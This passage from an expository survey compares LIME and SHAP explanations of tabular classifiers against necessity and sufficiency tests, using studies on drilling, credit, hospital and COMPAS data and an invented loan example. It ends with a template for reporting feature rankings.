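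This comparison could explain all the passes and failures. Suppose that feature 3 has a necessity of 0.3 in every model, features 2 and 4 have 0.2, and all other features have 0. The next table combines these invented scores with the published counts. For example, with naive Bayes, SHAP ranks feature 3 second for 50 prospects and feature 2 or 4 second for 24, so the average necessity of the second-ranked feature is (50 × 0.3 + 24 × 0.2)/101 = 0.20.

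| Average necessity with the invented scores | LIME, first place | LIME, second place | SHAP, first place | SHAP, second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Random forest | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Voting ensemble | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

As in the study, naive Bayes and the ensemble fail under both methods, and the other two pass. LIME gets its highest first-place score on the forest, because the forest is the only model for which it usually ranks feature 3 first. The real scores probably differ between models, so this doesn't prove the study's results arose this way. But it shows that a failure for naive Bayes need not mean that LIME and SHAP work worse on it.

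The example also shows that a pass can mean little. On the forest, LIME and SHAP both pass, even though LIME most often ranks feature 3 first and SHAP most often ranks feature 4 first. SHAP passes narrowly, because features with a score of 0 rank second for 24 prospects and first for only seven.

### Two ways to average the scores

The calculation above first computes one global score for each feature by averaging over many prospects. To score second place, for example, it then finds the second-ranked feature in each prospect's explanation, looks up that feature's global score, and averages these scores across prospects. A figure in the paper and Chowdhury and colleagues' 2023 slides describe this procedure. The paper's text describes a different one, in which each prospect gets its own score for whichever feature holds that place in its explanation.

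Case-by-case scores and looked-up scores can give very different results. Suppose feature A decides the prediction for half of the prospects and feature B decides it for the other half, and an explanation method always ranks the deciding feature first. Case-by-case scoring gives first place a necessity of 1 and second place a necessity of 0. Looked-up scoring gives both places 0.5, because A and B each have a global score of 0.5, so a perfect set of explanations looks useless.

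A more basic problem with looked-up scores is that their averages depend only on how often each feature holds each rank, so shuffling the explanations among prospects would not change them. If the published charts use looked-up scores, the study tests whether LIME and SHAP tend to favour features that matter across the whole dataset, but it can't show whether an explanation is right for the prospect it is supposed to explain.

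Scores for individual cases avoid this, but their signs matter. Suppose a linear model approves a case if its score is above 0. The average case scores 0, and this one scores 0.8, from contributions of −2.0, +1.8 and +1.0. The feature with the negative contribution ranks first by absolute size. Replacing its value with the average raises the score to 2.8, so the prediction stays the same. Replacing either of the other two with its average lowers the score below 0 and flips the prediction. The top-ranked feature is therefore the only one of the three that isn't necessary, even though the SHAP values are correct. One should separate the features that support the prediction from those that count against it before testing necessity.

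### How much weight the drilling study can bear

The study used one private dataset and one split. Its code is public, but nobody outside the project can rerun it on the same prospects. The global scores were meant to let experts check the results against their own knowledge, but readers can't do this because the study replaced the feature names with numbers for confidentiality.

The paper reports no significance test. If changing a feature flips either all or none of a prospect's predictions, a necessity score of 0.15 from 101 prospects has a standard error of 0.036. The scores for first and second place would have to differ by much more than a few hundredths to show that either is more necessary.

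The two failures are also not independent, because naive Bayes dominates the ensemble. Feature 3 is the most common second feature in both models, with 50 and 60 prospects under SHAP. The result is therefore closer to one failure among three models than to two among four. The sufficiency results may also overlap. Under SHAP, feature 4 is the most common top feature in all four models, so if it is also the most sufficient feature in each, the four passes largely reflect the same fact.

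Some details of the dataset don't match. The paper reports 35 features, but its tables average the low-level counts over 23 features, which gives a total of 30 when the high-level features are included. The 2023 slides list 33 features and 350 prospects, while the accuracies imply 335 prospects. These discrepancies wouldn't reverse the results, but they add to the doubt about which procedure produced the charts.

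The study is still useful evidence that the top-ranked feature isn't always the most necessary one. It is much weaker evidence about which explanation method suits which classifier, though the authors also offer it as evidence for that.

### Credit, income and hospital data

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on three public datasets by searching for counterfactuals. The datasets on incomes and on loans from the company LendingClub had eight features each, and German Credit had 20. For 200 test cases per dataset, they let the search change only the feature ranked first, second or third, and requested between one and eight counterfactuals.

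On German Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and the scores were often below 30%. Changing features outside the top three produced a counterfactual almost every time. That comparison is unfair to the top features because the search could change all 17 other features at once but only one top feature at a time. When it could change all of the top three together, necessity rose but stayed below 100% if the search had to find more than one counterfactual. A comparison with three randomly chosen features would have shown whether the top three were more necessary than other features.

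The LendingClub data have one dominant feature, the seven-level grade that LendingClub assigns to each loan. LIME ranked it first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature nearly always flipped the prediction when the search had to find only one counterfactual. The necessity score fell quickly as the researchers requested more counterfactuals, partly because changing a seven-level grade can produce at most six.

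Across the three datasets, higher-ranked features were mostly more necessary, except for LIME's second-ranked feature on the income data, which was usually the person's level of education. Calling a feature "most important" therefore had some meaning as a comparison with other features, even where changing that feature usually failed to flip the prediction.

A larger exception appeared in a hospital dataset with 222 features, 200 of which record whether a patient has a particular complaint. A neural network predicted which emergency patients the hospital would admit. Among SHAP's top features, lower-ranked ones were again less necessary. But changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second.

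The researchers traced this to the Emergency Severity Index, a rating by the triage nurse, which LIME ranked third for about 26% of the patients. As in the drilling study, one influential feature ranked lower was enough to disrupt the order. The search may have exaggerated the effect, because changing a severity rating can produce several counterfactuals, while changing a yes-or-no complaint can produce only one.

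In the same dataset, LIME and SHAP importance scores were almost uncorrelated. Triage features and demographic features such as race and insurance status ranked lower under LIME than in a ranking based on counterfactuals. Someone who looked only at LIME might conclude that the model hardly uses demographic information, but SHAP and the counterfactuals suggest otherwise.

### Why the sufficiency results seem to conflict

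Sufficiency was near zero for the top features on the income, German Credit and hospital data, and below 20% on LendingClub with the DiCE search. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the features SHAP ranked higher did tend to have higher sufficiency. This is compatible with the low scores because a ranking depends only on the order of the scores, so a feature with a sufficiency of 0.04 is still ranked correctly above one with 0.02.

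The definitions also differ. In the counterfactual version, a search program may change every feature except the one being tested. With 20 features, it can change the other 19, and it needs to find only a few combinations that flip the prediction. So almost any single feature will fail that test, whichever method ranked it first.

The contrast between necessity and sufficiency is clearer in images. Bharti and colleagues examined 20 brain scans in which a neural network had detected bleeding. Several popular explanation methods, including two based on Shapley values, found small sets of pixels that were sufficient for the prediction, but none found necessary sets. In scans with several areas of bleeding, one area could be enough for the network to predict a haemorrhage, so hiding only that area left evidence in the others. A method designed to find necessary pixels marked at least part of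 every area.

The experiment did not include LIME or any of the four classifiers. But tabular data often contain the same kind of redundancy, such as several measures of debt where the experiment had several haemorrhages. The drilling data are probably redundant in this way, since the classifiers did almost as well with only seven of the features.

### Rank correlations on a linear model

Pawar and colleagues examined the full ranking, not only the top three features. On three medical datasets, they trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes using a weighted sum of the features, as logistic regression does. For each test case, they ranked the features by the absolute value of their attributions and calculated Kendall's correlation between this ranking and the necessity and sufficiency rankings.

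| Average Kendall correlation | Heart disease (13 features) | Cervical cancer (24 features) | Diabetes (7 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and necessity | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| LIME and necessity | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| SHAP and sufficiency | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| LIME and sufficiency | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.44 means that 72% of feature pairs are in the same order in both rankings. LIME's correlation of 0.16 on cervical cancer corresponds to 58%, not far above the 50% expected from random rankings. SHAP did better than LIME on all three datasets.

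These correlations are moderate for such a simple model. Ranking by absolute size may have lowered them, since it gives high ranks to features that count against the prediction. They might well differ on a forest, where a feature's effect can depend on other features.

The figures are also averages over several neighbourhoods of artificial cases, so they don't describe LIME and SHAP as most people run them. Some neighbourhoods contained only cases from the other class, some only cases from the same class, and some a mixture. The choice of neighbourhood made a large difference. On heart disease, SHAP's correlation with necessity was 0.61 with cases from the other class and 0.20 with cases from the same class. LIME needs both classes to fit its linear model, and it did best with a balanced mixture, which gave a correlation about a third higher than the standard settings.

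The breakdown of the sufficiency results by neighbourhood seems to contain numbers copied from the wrong row. In the SHAP row for diabetes, six of the eight numbers are identical to those for cervical cancer. None of the repeated numbers is above 0.44, although the row's stated average is 0.67. That average may be correct, as it is close to the 0.65 for necessity. The repeated numbers cast doubt on the sufficiency breakdown for diabetes, but not on the necessity table, where the two rows differ.

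Pawar and colleagues also tested groups of neighbouring features, such as the first and second together, then the second and third. The correlations changed little with group size, though SHAP's correlation with necessity fell slightly from single features to pairs. That drop is consistent with how SHAP works, since it gives each feature its own share of a prediction and doesn't score combinations.

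### How much of the agreement is built in

SHAP, LIME and the necessity and sufficiency scores all measure how the classifier's output changes when feature values are changed, so some agreement between them follows from their definitions. For SHAP, one can calculate how much.

Suppose SHAP explains the predicted class, coded as 1 for the class of the explained case and 0 for the other class. SHAP averages over all sets of the other features, and two of these sets matter here.

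- When all the other features are known, adding the last one raises the output from the share of replacements that keep the class to 1. The difference is the share that flip it, which is the necessity score.
- When no other feature is known, adding the first one shows what happens if every background case receives the explained case's value. If this moves no case out of the class, the difference is the sufficiency score multiplied by the share of cases in the other class.

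This assumes that the test draws its values and cases from the same rows as SHAP. With only two features, there are no other sets, so SHAP is simply the average of these two effects. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues provide an example to check it on. Their model says yes when

0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5

where both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the case to explain has the value 1 for both. The model says no to 97.2% of all cases.

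| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Average of necessity and 0.972 × sufficiency | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Published SHAP value, training data as background | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Published SHAP value, median as background | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The third and fourth rows match apart from sampling error. In this model, testing SHAP against the two scores is close to testing it against the quantities it is calculated from.

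In the last row, the only background case has the median value of 0.5 for both features. Setting x₁ to 1 is then enough for a yes, so SHAP gives x₂ a score of zero, even though changing x₂ flips the prediction half of the time. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues used medians as the background in their main experiments because KernelSHAP is slow with many background rows, and they acknowledged that this could limit SHAP. Some of SHAP's failures in those experiments may come from the background and not from the method.

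The built-in part of the agreement shrinks as the number of features, d, grows, because each of the two sets has a weight of 1/d in the formula. Together they make up 29% of the weight with seven features and 6% with 35. The sets in between mix both properties, so they can add to the agreement or reduce it. If SHAP explains probabilities, as it usually does for these classifiers, the link is even weaker, because a large change in probability may not change the predicted class.

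Pawar and colleagues describe this overlap in terms of how KernelSHAP weights cases, and see it as the reason for SHAP's lead over LIME. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to artificial cases that share either very few or nearly all of their values with the explained case, and these resemble the cases in the sufficiency and necessity tests. If they are right, the lead reflects how similar the calculations are more than which explanation is better. The effect of neighbourhoods also suggests this, because the sufficiency score uses only cases from the other class, and SHAP correlated best with it when it used only those cases too.

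Watson and colleagues compared the features ranked highest by SHAP with those chosen by LENS, their own algorithm for finding sufficient sets. They tested sets of one to nine features on German Credit and a collection of emails, using a tree ensemble similar to a random forest. The LENS choice was more informative at every size. But a method designed for a test usually does better on it, so this mainly shows that SHAP isn't the best tool for finding sufficient sets.

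The objection is less clear for LIME. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues argue that LIME also estimates a kind of sufficiency, since its coefficient compares how likely the class is with and without the feature's value among nearby cases. If so, LIME should correlate more strongly with sufficiency than with necessity, but in Pawar and colleagues' results the two correlations differ by no more than 0.02 on any dataset.

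The tests are still useful because SHAP and LIME can fail them despite the built-in agreement, but that agreement makes a failure more informative than a pass. SHAP's success on sufficiency in the drilling study is roughly what one would expect from its formula, while the failures on naive Bayes need an explanation, such as redundancy, signs or how the researchers averaged.

A pass is more convincing if the replacement values come from rows that SHAP didn't use as background data, so that the two calculations don't share sampling errors. The test should also include a control that gives each case another case's explanation, to check whether a pass depends on using the case's own explanation.

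### Related work since 2025

*A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability*, the journal version of the drilling study, appeared in *Geophysics* in May 2025. A university repository lists two citations for it. No one else seems to have repeated the test on all four classifiers, and outsiders can't repeat it exactly because the data are private. But anyone can run the method on public data, and it needs only predictions from the trained models.

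The closest recent work tests faithfulness (how well the attributions match the model's behaviour) and robustness (how stable they are when the input changes slightly) instead of necessity and sufficiency. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used these measures to compare LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which removes features and records how the prediction changes. With the kernel settings in that benchmark, LIME's results varied a lot and had low faithfulness. KernelSHAP was the least robust of the three overall, although its worst cases were less extreme than those of feature ablation.

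The benchmark also found only a weak relationship between the quality of a model's predictions and the quality of its explanations. Unexpectedly, models with better predictions tended to have explanations that were more sensitive to small changes in the input, possibly because their datasets were more complex. Good accuracy therefore can't replace a direct test of the explanations. LIME's results would also need checking with other kernel settings before one could blame the method itself.

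## What a disagreement means and what to report

A study that compares rankings across classifiers and also tests the top features needs to combine the two results, because rankings that differ can each be correct for their own classifier, and a ranking that stays the same can be wrong for all of them.

### Four possible outcomes

| | Top features pass the test on every classifier | Top features fail on at least one classifier |
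|---|---|---|
| **Same ranking for all classifiers** | The classifiers rely on the same features | The explanation method may be hiding differences, or the test may not suit redundant features |
| **Different rankings** | The classifiers rely on different features, or on the same ones to different degrees | The difference may come from the explanations and isn't yet evidence about the classifiers |

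A reasonable standard for passing is that the top k features score clearly higher than both k random features and the top k from another case's explanation. Whether to score necessity or sufficiency depends on the purpose. Necessity suits an applicant who wants to overturn a refusal and needs to know which values it depends on. An auditor who asks which values are enough for a refusal needs sufficiency. Krishna and colleagues hoped for metrics that would show which of two conflicting explanations is reliable, but such metrics can also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces some of these conflicts to explanations that don't specify exactly what is being claimed, so the claim has to be determined from how the explanation is used.

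If the rankings agree and pass the necessity and sufficiency tests, the classifiers rely on the same features. This is most likely when a few features carry most of the signal, as blood sugar does for diabetes. Agreement doesn't show that those features matter in the world, because all the classifiers learned from the same data. For example, several newsgroup classifiers could all rely on the word "Posting", and their rankings would still agree and pass.

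If the rankings agree but fail the necessity or sufficiency test, the explanation method may be smoothing away differences between the classifiers, as LIME can with a wide kernel. Models can also respond differently to the same top feature. When Spieker and colleagues shifted the top feature shared by two wine-quality models, the two predictions did not move in the same direction in 14% of comparisons. The test can also be at fault if it changes only one feature at a time, as it was for the model that needed any two of three features.

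Another check for this outcome is to shuffle the training labels, retrain the classifier and explain it again. If the ranking stays the same, it doesn't reflect what the classifier learned. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend this kind of check for every attribution study, although their survey lists no published results from it for LIME or KernelSHAP.

The loan case is an example of rankings that differ across classifiers but still pass the necessity and sufficiency tests. The table gives the applicant's probability of default when one feature is replaced with values from the background data. The logistic regression figures are approximate.

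| | Forest (53%) | Logistic regression (52%) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments replaced | 27% | 44% |
| Debt share replaced | 33% | 28% |

For this applicant, each model's top feature is necessary under both models, because replacing either one brings the probability below 50%. The different order therefore matters less than it seemed. The models do differ in the size of the effects, which counting flips alone would miss. Replacing late payments lowers the forest's probability by 26 points and logistic regression's by about 8.

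If the rankings differ and some of them fail, one has to find the cause before drawing any conclusion about the classifiers.

### Finding the cause

Sarpong and Commey suggest checking first that both explanations use the same output and the same features, then that they treat absent features in the same way, and then how large the sampling error is. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement. This works well for using SHAP to compare classifiers. Applied strictly, though, it would never allow the conclusion that LIME and SHAP disagree, because LIME has no absent features in SHAP's sense. Converting LIME's slopes into contributions first helps with that comparison.

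| Cause | How it shows itself | Test that singles it out | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer noise | Features with similar attributions swap places between runs | Rerun the explanation on the same model with new seeds | Add samples, and treat features that still swap as tied |
| Different output scales | For one model, the base value and SHAP values don't add up to the predicted probability | Do this sum for every model | Recompute everything as probabilities |
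| Slope against contribution | LIME and SHAP disagree most on features whose values are near the average | Multiply unbinned LIME coefficients by the standardised distance from the mean | Choose the measure that fits the question |
| Correlated features | The features that swap places measure nearly the same thing | Add up the attributions in each related group and compare the groups | Rank the groups |
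| Interactions | Rankings differ only for certain combinations of values | Compare a feature's effect when added first and when added last, in log-odds where possible | Report the features together, with both effects |
| Models that really differ | The disagreement exceeds the noise floor and survives the other tests | Change each model's top feature in both models, and see whether each model responds more to its own | Explain the model in use, and report that others differ |

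Checking the sum is the quickest of these tests. Logistic regression's prediction for our applicant is 22 percentage points above the model's average prediction, so its SHAP values should add up to 0.22 if they are in probabilities, or about 0.9 if they are in log-odds.

The causes can overlap. Two models may rely on different copies of income because the models really differ, and an interaction that only the forest can represent is also a real difference. In these cases, the test shows what kind of difference it is. Correlated features can also make two explanations of a single model disagree if the explanations treat absent features differently, as with income and savings earlier. *GRANITE* (2026) is a method for finding regions of the data where such explanations agree.

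### Do the methods answer different questions?

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues argue that explanation methods complement each other, so an analyst should consult several. On their hospital data, LIME ranked the patients' complaints first, SHAP ranked demographic features first, and the counterfactual-based ranking put triage features first. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, also treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model.

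The argument is convincing where one can name the question that each ranking answers, as with slopes and contributions. Elsewhere it could be used to excuse any disagreement, even one between two LIME runs that answer the same question with different seeds. It also only partly explains the hospital results. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues say that LIME and SHAP both measure a kind of sufficiency but average over different cases. The gap between complaints and demographic features could therefore come from those cases or from an error.

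Real differences between models are often uneven across cases. In an earlier example, an interaction changed the top feature for only one of four combinations of values. Uneven disagreement therefore doesn't rule out a related argument, that different classifiers capture complementary aspects of the data. Thackshanaramana rejects that argument because the classifiers agree on some cases and disagree sharply on others, reasoning that complementary classifiers would disagree about equally everywhere.

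### Should high-stakes decisions use interpretable models instead?

Günther and colleagues report that Cynthia Rudin called in 2019 for an end to post-hoc explanations, which are computed for a model after training, because they can be "misleading and often wrong". Her alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a linear formula.

The risk of manipulation is a good reason to agree with her. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues on models that discriminate against real people but get explanations that look harmless. LIME and KernelSHAP query a model with artificial cases, many of which look unlike real data, and these models behave differently on those cases. A lender could use such a model to hide discrimination, and an applicant who saw only the explanation couldn't tell. Logistic regression may also give up little accuracy, since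 it did about as well as the other classifiers on the drilling data and was only a few points behind XGBoost on Thackshanaramana's datasets.

With a readable model, you can check whether an explanation is right about that model, but not whether an equally good model would give different reasons. Logistic regression and Gaussian naive Bayes are both sums of one-feature terms, yet they can rank the same applicant's features in opposite orders. Even when you read a feature's contribution directly from the formula, you have to choose a baseline.

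For decisions about individuals, Rudin's advice to use a readable model seems right whenever one is about as accurate, because it avoids the errors that a separate explanation method can introduce. The advice is much less helpful to someone who wants to learn what drives defaults in general.

### Reporting only what good models agree on

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) address that second problem in *Partial Order in Chaos*. They keep a statement about a case only if it holds for every model with an acceptable error. There are three kinds of statement: the prediction is above or below average, a feature's attribution is positive or negative, and one feature has a larger attribution than another. They drop features whose attribution doesn't have the same sign in all of these models. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unordered.

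Their first example shows why they don't average across models. They trained five neural networks on artificial data in which the first two features were equally important by design. Four networks ranked the second feature above the first, as did the average over all five. The fifth network, which had the second-lowest error, reversed the order. The partial order leaves these two features unranked relative to each other but places both above the third, as all five networks did.

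The method is easy to apply to the loan case, using the SHAP values of logistic regression, naive Bayes and the forest.

| Feature | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes | Forest | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +8 | +11 | +18 | Raises the risk |
| Debt share | +24 | +6 | +12 | Raises the risk, and outranks income |
| Income | −9 | −4 | −5 | Lowers the risk |
| Years in job | −1 | +25 | −2 | None, because the signs differ |

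Late payments can't be ranked against the debt share, or even against income, which logistic regression ranks slightly above late payments. With four features, there are ten possible statements, four about signs and six about the order of pairs. The three models agree on three signs and one pair, so four of the ten statements hold for all three. Laberge and colleagues use the share of statements that hold, averaged over the dataset, to choose the error tolerance. A higher tolerance admits more models, which can remove statements but not add them.

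Every statement that holds for all the models also holds for a soft-voting ensemble of them. If the models agree on the sign of each feature's attribution, the size of the ensemble's attribution is the weighted average of the models' sizes, so a feature with a larger attribution than another in every model also has a larger one in the ensemble. With weights of 1:5:1, years in the job ranks first in the ensemble, but the debt share still outranks income.

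For random forests, Laberge and colleagues train 1,000 trees and consider all the forests that contain at least m of them, choosing m so that the forests stay within the error tolerance. A forest's SHAP value for a feature is the average of its trees' values, so the lowest value any of these forests can give the feature is the average of the m lowest tree values. They can therefore find it by sorting the tree values instead of searching through every forest.

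The results can be informative despite the strict standard. For the third most expensive house in a set of 1,446, every acceptable model ranked the overall quality of materials and finish first. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage was left out of the results because the acceptable models disagreed on the sign of its attribution, although the best model made it clearly negative. All of these models were additive, so people can read them directly, but that did not prevent the disagreement.

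Another of their examples shows the main weakness of the approach. They trained models to imitate the risk scores that the COMPAS software gives criminal defendants. Using integrated gradients instead of SHAP, they compared a 22-year-old Black man who had no prior offences and a high score with a 54-year-old white man who had three priors and a low score. The best model's explanation suggested that race raised the younger man's score. Models with a loss up to 2% higher disagreed on the sign of that effect, so race was removed from the explanation, while age still ranked first. This shows that race isn't needed to reproduce the difference between the scores. It can't rule out that COMPAS uses race, as Laberge and colleagues acknowledge, because they had no access to the software.

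Partial orders are suited to conclusions about the data, but the explanation of a particular decision should describe the model that produced it. If a lender's model lowers an applicant's score because of race, the lender can't defend the decision by showing that other good models would not do so.

### What the reader must know about the model

Günther and colleagues ask what anyone can learn from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other cases that was still possible before the explanation was given.

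Logistic regression is the best case, because someone who knows that the model is a logistic regression can recover all of it from one explanation. Suppose an applicant with three late payments learns that they contributed +1.0 to the log-odds and that the average applicant has one. The weight must be 0.5 per late payment. The applicant can work out the other weights in the same way, unless a value is exactly average, and then use the prediction to find the constant.

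Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values rule out nothing for decision trees of unlimited depth. The values depend only on the average prediction and on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the explained case. If the features are continuous, a random sample of other people will share none of these values. A deep enough tree can therefore give those people any predictions and still produce the same SHAP values. The same is true for any finite number of explanations. If the depth has a known limit, SHAP becomes informative, because a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves and can't produce every possible set of predictions.

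By contrast, a rule that guarantees the prediction without exception is informative for trees of any depth, because it determines the prediction for a whole region. If the rule has even a few exceptions, the negative result applies again. This is a good argument for the exact sufficient sets that logic-based methods compute.

The theorem is less damaging in practice than it sounds. It assumes continuous features, but late payments are a count, and many applicants have the same one. It also relies on arbitrarily deep trees, which a forest trained on a few hundred rows can't have. However, an explanation counts as "informative" if it rules out a single pattern, so even an informative one may still reveal little. The paper leaves the question of how much information explanations give to future work. Günther and colleagues still consider explanations useful for debugging and exploration. A report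 should state the type of model and the maximum depth of its trees, and it should not present a forest's attributions as a guide to what the forest would predict for someone else.

### A reliability score for a single case

Thackshanaramana proposes a number that summarises how far an explanation depends on the choice of model. For k models that predict the same class for case x, the score is the average rank correlation over all pairs of models:

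R(x) = 2 / [k(k − 1)] × Σ ρ(model i, model j)

An explanation with a score above 0.7 counts as stable and can be reported with confidence. Between 0.5 and 0.7, it is tentative, and the report should disclose the uncertainty. Below 0.5, no single model's explanation should count as definitive. In Thackshanaramana's COMPAS example, a defendant whose explanation scores 0.38 would go to human review.

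Thackshanaramana validated the score by computing it from four models and checking the explanation against a fifth. The explanation agreed with the fifth model in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 and in 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5, so the score separates stable cases from unstable ones. But the thresholds come from the same datasets as the validation, and the paper doesn't define agreement with the fifth model. Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic without formal guarantees.

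The choice of models matters more than the thresholds. In the study, six of the ten pairs compared two tree-based models. If those six pairs correlate at 0.95 and the four pairs with logistic regression correlate at 0.4, R(x) is 0.73 and the explanation counts as stable. The fifth model in the validation was usually another tree-based model.

The loan case shows two more ways to distort the score. Suppose naive Bayes refuses our applicant, as the other two models do.

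| Models and ranking rule | R(x) |
|---|---|
| Three models, features ranked by absolute size | −0.20 |
| The same models, features ranked by signed value | 0.47 |
| Three models and their equal-weight ensemble, absolute size | 0.10 |

Ranking by signed value, as the paper's sample code does, can raise the score from clear disagreement to just below the 0.5 threshold. Adding the ensemble also raises the score, although the ensemble only averages the other three models. It is better to leave ensembles out, use one model per classifier family and publish the individual correlations.

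Even a well-constructed score measures only how well the rankings agree. Five models can have the same ranking even if it fails the necessity test on all of them, and a low score doesn't mean the explanation of the lender's own model is wrong. Computing the score also requires several trained models, so a lender could do it while choosing a model, but someone with access to only one model couldn't.

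### A template for reporting a ranking

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for attribution studies covers the output and features explained, the baseline, the treatment of absent features, sampling and uncertainty, the method's mathematical guarantees, and the results of checks. The checklist is meant for a single model, so a report comparing classifiers also needs the other models' results and the necessity and sufficiency scores.

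Sarpong and Commey list claims from published papers that attributions alone can't support, such as that a feature is important in the real world or that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. "Irrelevant" and "twice as important" are also phrases to avoid. Spieker and colleagues found that 26% to 33% of features with near-zero attributions still noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation when shifted. In 33% to 70% of cases, the ratio between the top two attributions didn't match the ratio between the models' responses to equal shifts. That test favours methods that measure slopes, but the result is reason enough not to rely on ratios between attributions without checking them.

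The entries below extend the invented loan case and can be replaced line by line.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Why did this lender's model refuse this applicant? |
| Model | Random forest of 500 trees with a maximum depth of 8; 74% accuracy on held-out loans |
| Prediction | 53% probability of default; average 30%; refusal above 50% |
| Explanation | SHAP values for the probability, with 500 training rows as background and absent features treated as independent; software versions, settings and seeds in the appendix |
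| Ranking | Late payments +18, debt share +12, income −5, years in job −2 (percentage points, ranked by absolute size) |
| Sampling error | Standard error of 2 points each; the first two places are significant at the 5% level, the order of the last two is not |
| Retraining | Late payments ranked first in 17 of 20 forests trained on resampled rows |
| Necessity | Replacement values from the training data flipped the refusal 70% of the time for late payments, 60% for the debt share and 95% for both together; the average for all pairs of features was 50% |
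| Sufficiency | Giving approved applicants three late payments led to refusal for 12% of them |
| Unrealistic cases | The test discarded 8% of altered cases as too far from the data; the scores barely changed |
| Other models | Logistic regression is about as accurate and also refuses, at 52%; it agrees on all four signs but ranks the debt share first and late payments third (rank correlation 0.4) |
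| Supported conclusion | The refusal by this model depended on late payments and the debt share |
| Unsupported conclusions | That late payments cause defaults, that they matter more than the debt share in every good model, or that paying on time from now on would lead to approval |
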